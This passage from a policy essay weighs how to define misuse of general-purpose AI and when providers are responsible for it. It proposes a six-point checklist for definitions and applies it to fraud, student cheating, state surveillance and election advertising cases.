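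Even a company that gave up control over the definition of harmful use would have to decide when to stop consulting the public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams it funded found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeatedly drafting and revising a model's rules, and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined so that lasting disagreements stay on record. In a simulation, this process withstood bad actors making up half of the citizens. That result depends on the assumption that 75% of the people in the deliberative body meant well, and in practice somebody would have to choose those people.

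### When "it has many uses" excuses the provider

A use could count as misuse under any of these standards without the provider being to blame for it. Providers of general-purpose AI often say that they can't answer for everything customers do. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this argument appealing at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the argument is persuasive and when it isn't, and apply them to generative AI.

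*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to electricity to argue that providers should be excused when customers misuse it. A power company can be liable if its neglected lines start a fire, but it would make no sense to sue it because a customer misused electricity. This comparison separates the provider's own carelessness from the customer's conduct. A chatbot that readily writes fake bank messages is harder to classify, because the provider could have trained it differently.

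A provider's continuing control also matters. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, notes that the law doesn't blame hammer makers when people use hammers as weapons. It adds that creators of digital tools, unlike traditional toolmakers, have some ability to stop bad actors from continuing to use them. The hammer maker's excuse is therefore weaker for a provider that knows about the fraud and can close the fraudster's account than for one that has released its model for download, though the second provider had to decide whether the release was safe.

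Finally, preventing misuse can make a system less useful to everyone else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) observes that a toaster can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. No single method will block every harmful use of a flexible system without ruining what makes it useful. That is a good reason not to demand perfect prevention, but it doesn't excuse a provider from taking easy precautions. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), fears that liability for general-purpose tools would leave only big companies with large legal teams able to make them. He would rather regulate risky applications, which makes it even more important to be able to say which uses are harmful.

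### Six things a definition should state

None of the four standards is free of judgment, and each can fail where another succeeds. A definition can still let readers see what somebody is claiming and how they could show that it is wrong. To do this, it should state:

1. **The sense of misuse.** Is the complaint that the use departs from a purpose, breaks a rule or aims at harm?
2. **The standard and its author.** "Prohibited" should come with the name of the law or policy, who wrote it, and its date, because policies change.
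3. **The harm and who bears it.** "Harm to society" is too vague unless it says which people lose what.
4. **The intention required.** The person may have to want the harm, or it may be enough that they use it as a means, or knowingly take an unjustified risk of it.
5. **The baseline.** The harm is a loss compared with something, such as what the victim would have had if nobody had deceived her, or what the user could have done without AI.
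6. **A route to contest the verdict.** This should say who can appeal, to whom, and whether they can challenge the rule as well as its application.

A rule about fraud might say: "Under this policy, which the company wrote in November 2026, using the chatbot to obtain money or passwords by deceit is misuse in the harm sense. The harm is what the recipient loses compared with not being deceived. The user must intend to deceive but need not succeed, and can appeal to a reviewer who did not make the original decision." These three sentences leave little doubt about what someone accused of misuse would have to disprove.

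The information ministry could also fill in the list. It could say that the leaflets are misuse in the rule sense, that they break its own law against harming the state's image, that the state bears the harm, and that nobody can appeal. Its verdict would be clear and possibly true. Filling in the list wouldn't stop the ministry from choosing a bad standard, but it would let readers see that the ministry wrote the standard itself and named no person whom the leaflets hurt.

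The right to contest a verdict has to extend beyond users. Unlike a fraudster whose account is closed, citizens whose data an agency has searched may never find out, so they need to be notified or to have an independent body that can complain for them. Contesting the rule itself requires a different process. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that takes members of the public from reading a particular version of a bill on AI to publishing a proposed revision. Lawmakers don't have to accept the revision, but critics can use it to say exactly which words they would change.

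### The four cases

| | Fraudster | Student | State agency | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose sense | Misuse if the provider has excluded fraud | Misuse of the assignment, not obviously of the chatbot | Not misuse if the agency sets the purpose | Not obviously misuse of a video generator |
| Rule sense: standard and author | Misuse under criminal law and the main providers' policies | Misuse if the school forbids it | Legal, but may break a provider's policy | Misuse under OpenAI's policy; under Anthropic's if it misleads |
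| Harm, and who bears it | Lost passwords and money; the recipients | Unfair grading; classmates | Arrest or lost privacy; the citizens searched | False beliefs; voters |
| Intention | To take by deceit | To get a grade by deceit | Depends on why it wants the names | To win votes, perhaps by deceit |
| Baseline | No deceptive message | An essay the student wrote | No search | The same advert, clearly labelled |
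| Route to contest | Courts; the provider's appeal process | The school's appeal process | Courts, if citizens find out | The provider's appeal process; courts |
| Verdict in the harm sense | Firm: misuse | Depends on whether deceiving a teacher is a harm | Depends on the aim | Depends on whether the scenes mislead voters, and whether that is a harm |

The verdict on the fraudster is firm because almost every plausible standard supports it. The law forbids what he does, people with very different moral outlooks condemn it, and his victims lose something they plainly care about. His use could fall outside the definition of misuse only in the purpose sense, and only if the provider had described its chatbot as a tool for writing anything at all. Philosophical doubt about whether any moral standard is correct applies equally to murder, so it gives no special reason to hesitate about phishing.

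Whether the student breaks a rule is easy to settle by checking whether the school forbids chatbots, and a teacher who permits them has no complaint. Whether the student does *harm* is less clear. If the teacher grades on a curve, a higher mark for one student means a lower one for another, which is a definite loss to classmates. Otherwise, an evaluator has to decide whether deceiving the teacher is a harm in itself.

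In the state agency's case the standards conflict, as they did when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance. National law permits every step. Whether the search is misuse in the harm sense depends on the agency's aim. If the aim is to arrest critics, the search also fails Ball and Hackemann's test because it violates freedom of expression, provided we extend that test from alignment methods to other uses of AI. If the aim is to pay unclaimed pensions, the remaining question is whether searching everyone's data is an "arbitrary" interference with privacy. Finding out what data the agency reads and who else can see it would answer part of that question.

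Whether the campaign's adverts count as misuse depends most on the standard. An advert that gives the wrong polling day to keep opponents at home is misuse under nearly any standard, while a clearly labelled dramatisation is misuse only under a rule like OpenAI's. An advert with unlabelled invented scenes falls between these. Researchers could test whether viewers take the scenes for real footage. If most do, that would largely settle whether the advert misleads, but people could still disagree about whether an exaggerated but sincere warning wrongs the voters who believe it.

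### Whether there is time for this

Regulators may object that they can't wait for a complete definition while criminals are already using AI. Detailed definitions take time to negotiate, give companies' lawyers more wording to exploit and can be out of date by the time they take effect. *Law Proofing the Future* partly supports this objection, since its criticism of brittle rules applies to precise rules that fit only today's technology.

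But vague rules also cause delay. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that this duty depends on one definition of uncertain scope. The institute says OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A clearer definition might have led to an earlier report, even if it took longer to write.

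Regulators can also start with the clear cases, where a short rule is precise enough, rather than define every harmful use at once. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that AI companies' own documents combine bright-line rules, such as never giving serious help to people seeking mass-casualty weapons, with appeals to good character that nobody could turn into legal requirements. For fraud, criminal law already provides most of the definition.

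When a contested use seems urgent, a regulator can adopt a temporary rule, admit which of the six points it hasn't settled, and set a date on which the rule lapses unless renewed. OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning is partly like this, because the company says it wants to give society time to adapt, but the ban has no end date. Temporary rules tend to become permanent, and an expiry date helps only if whoever renews the rule has to justify it again.
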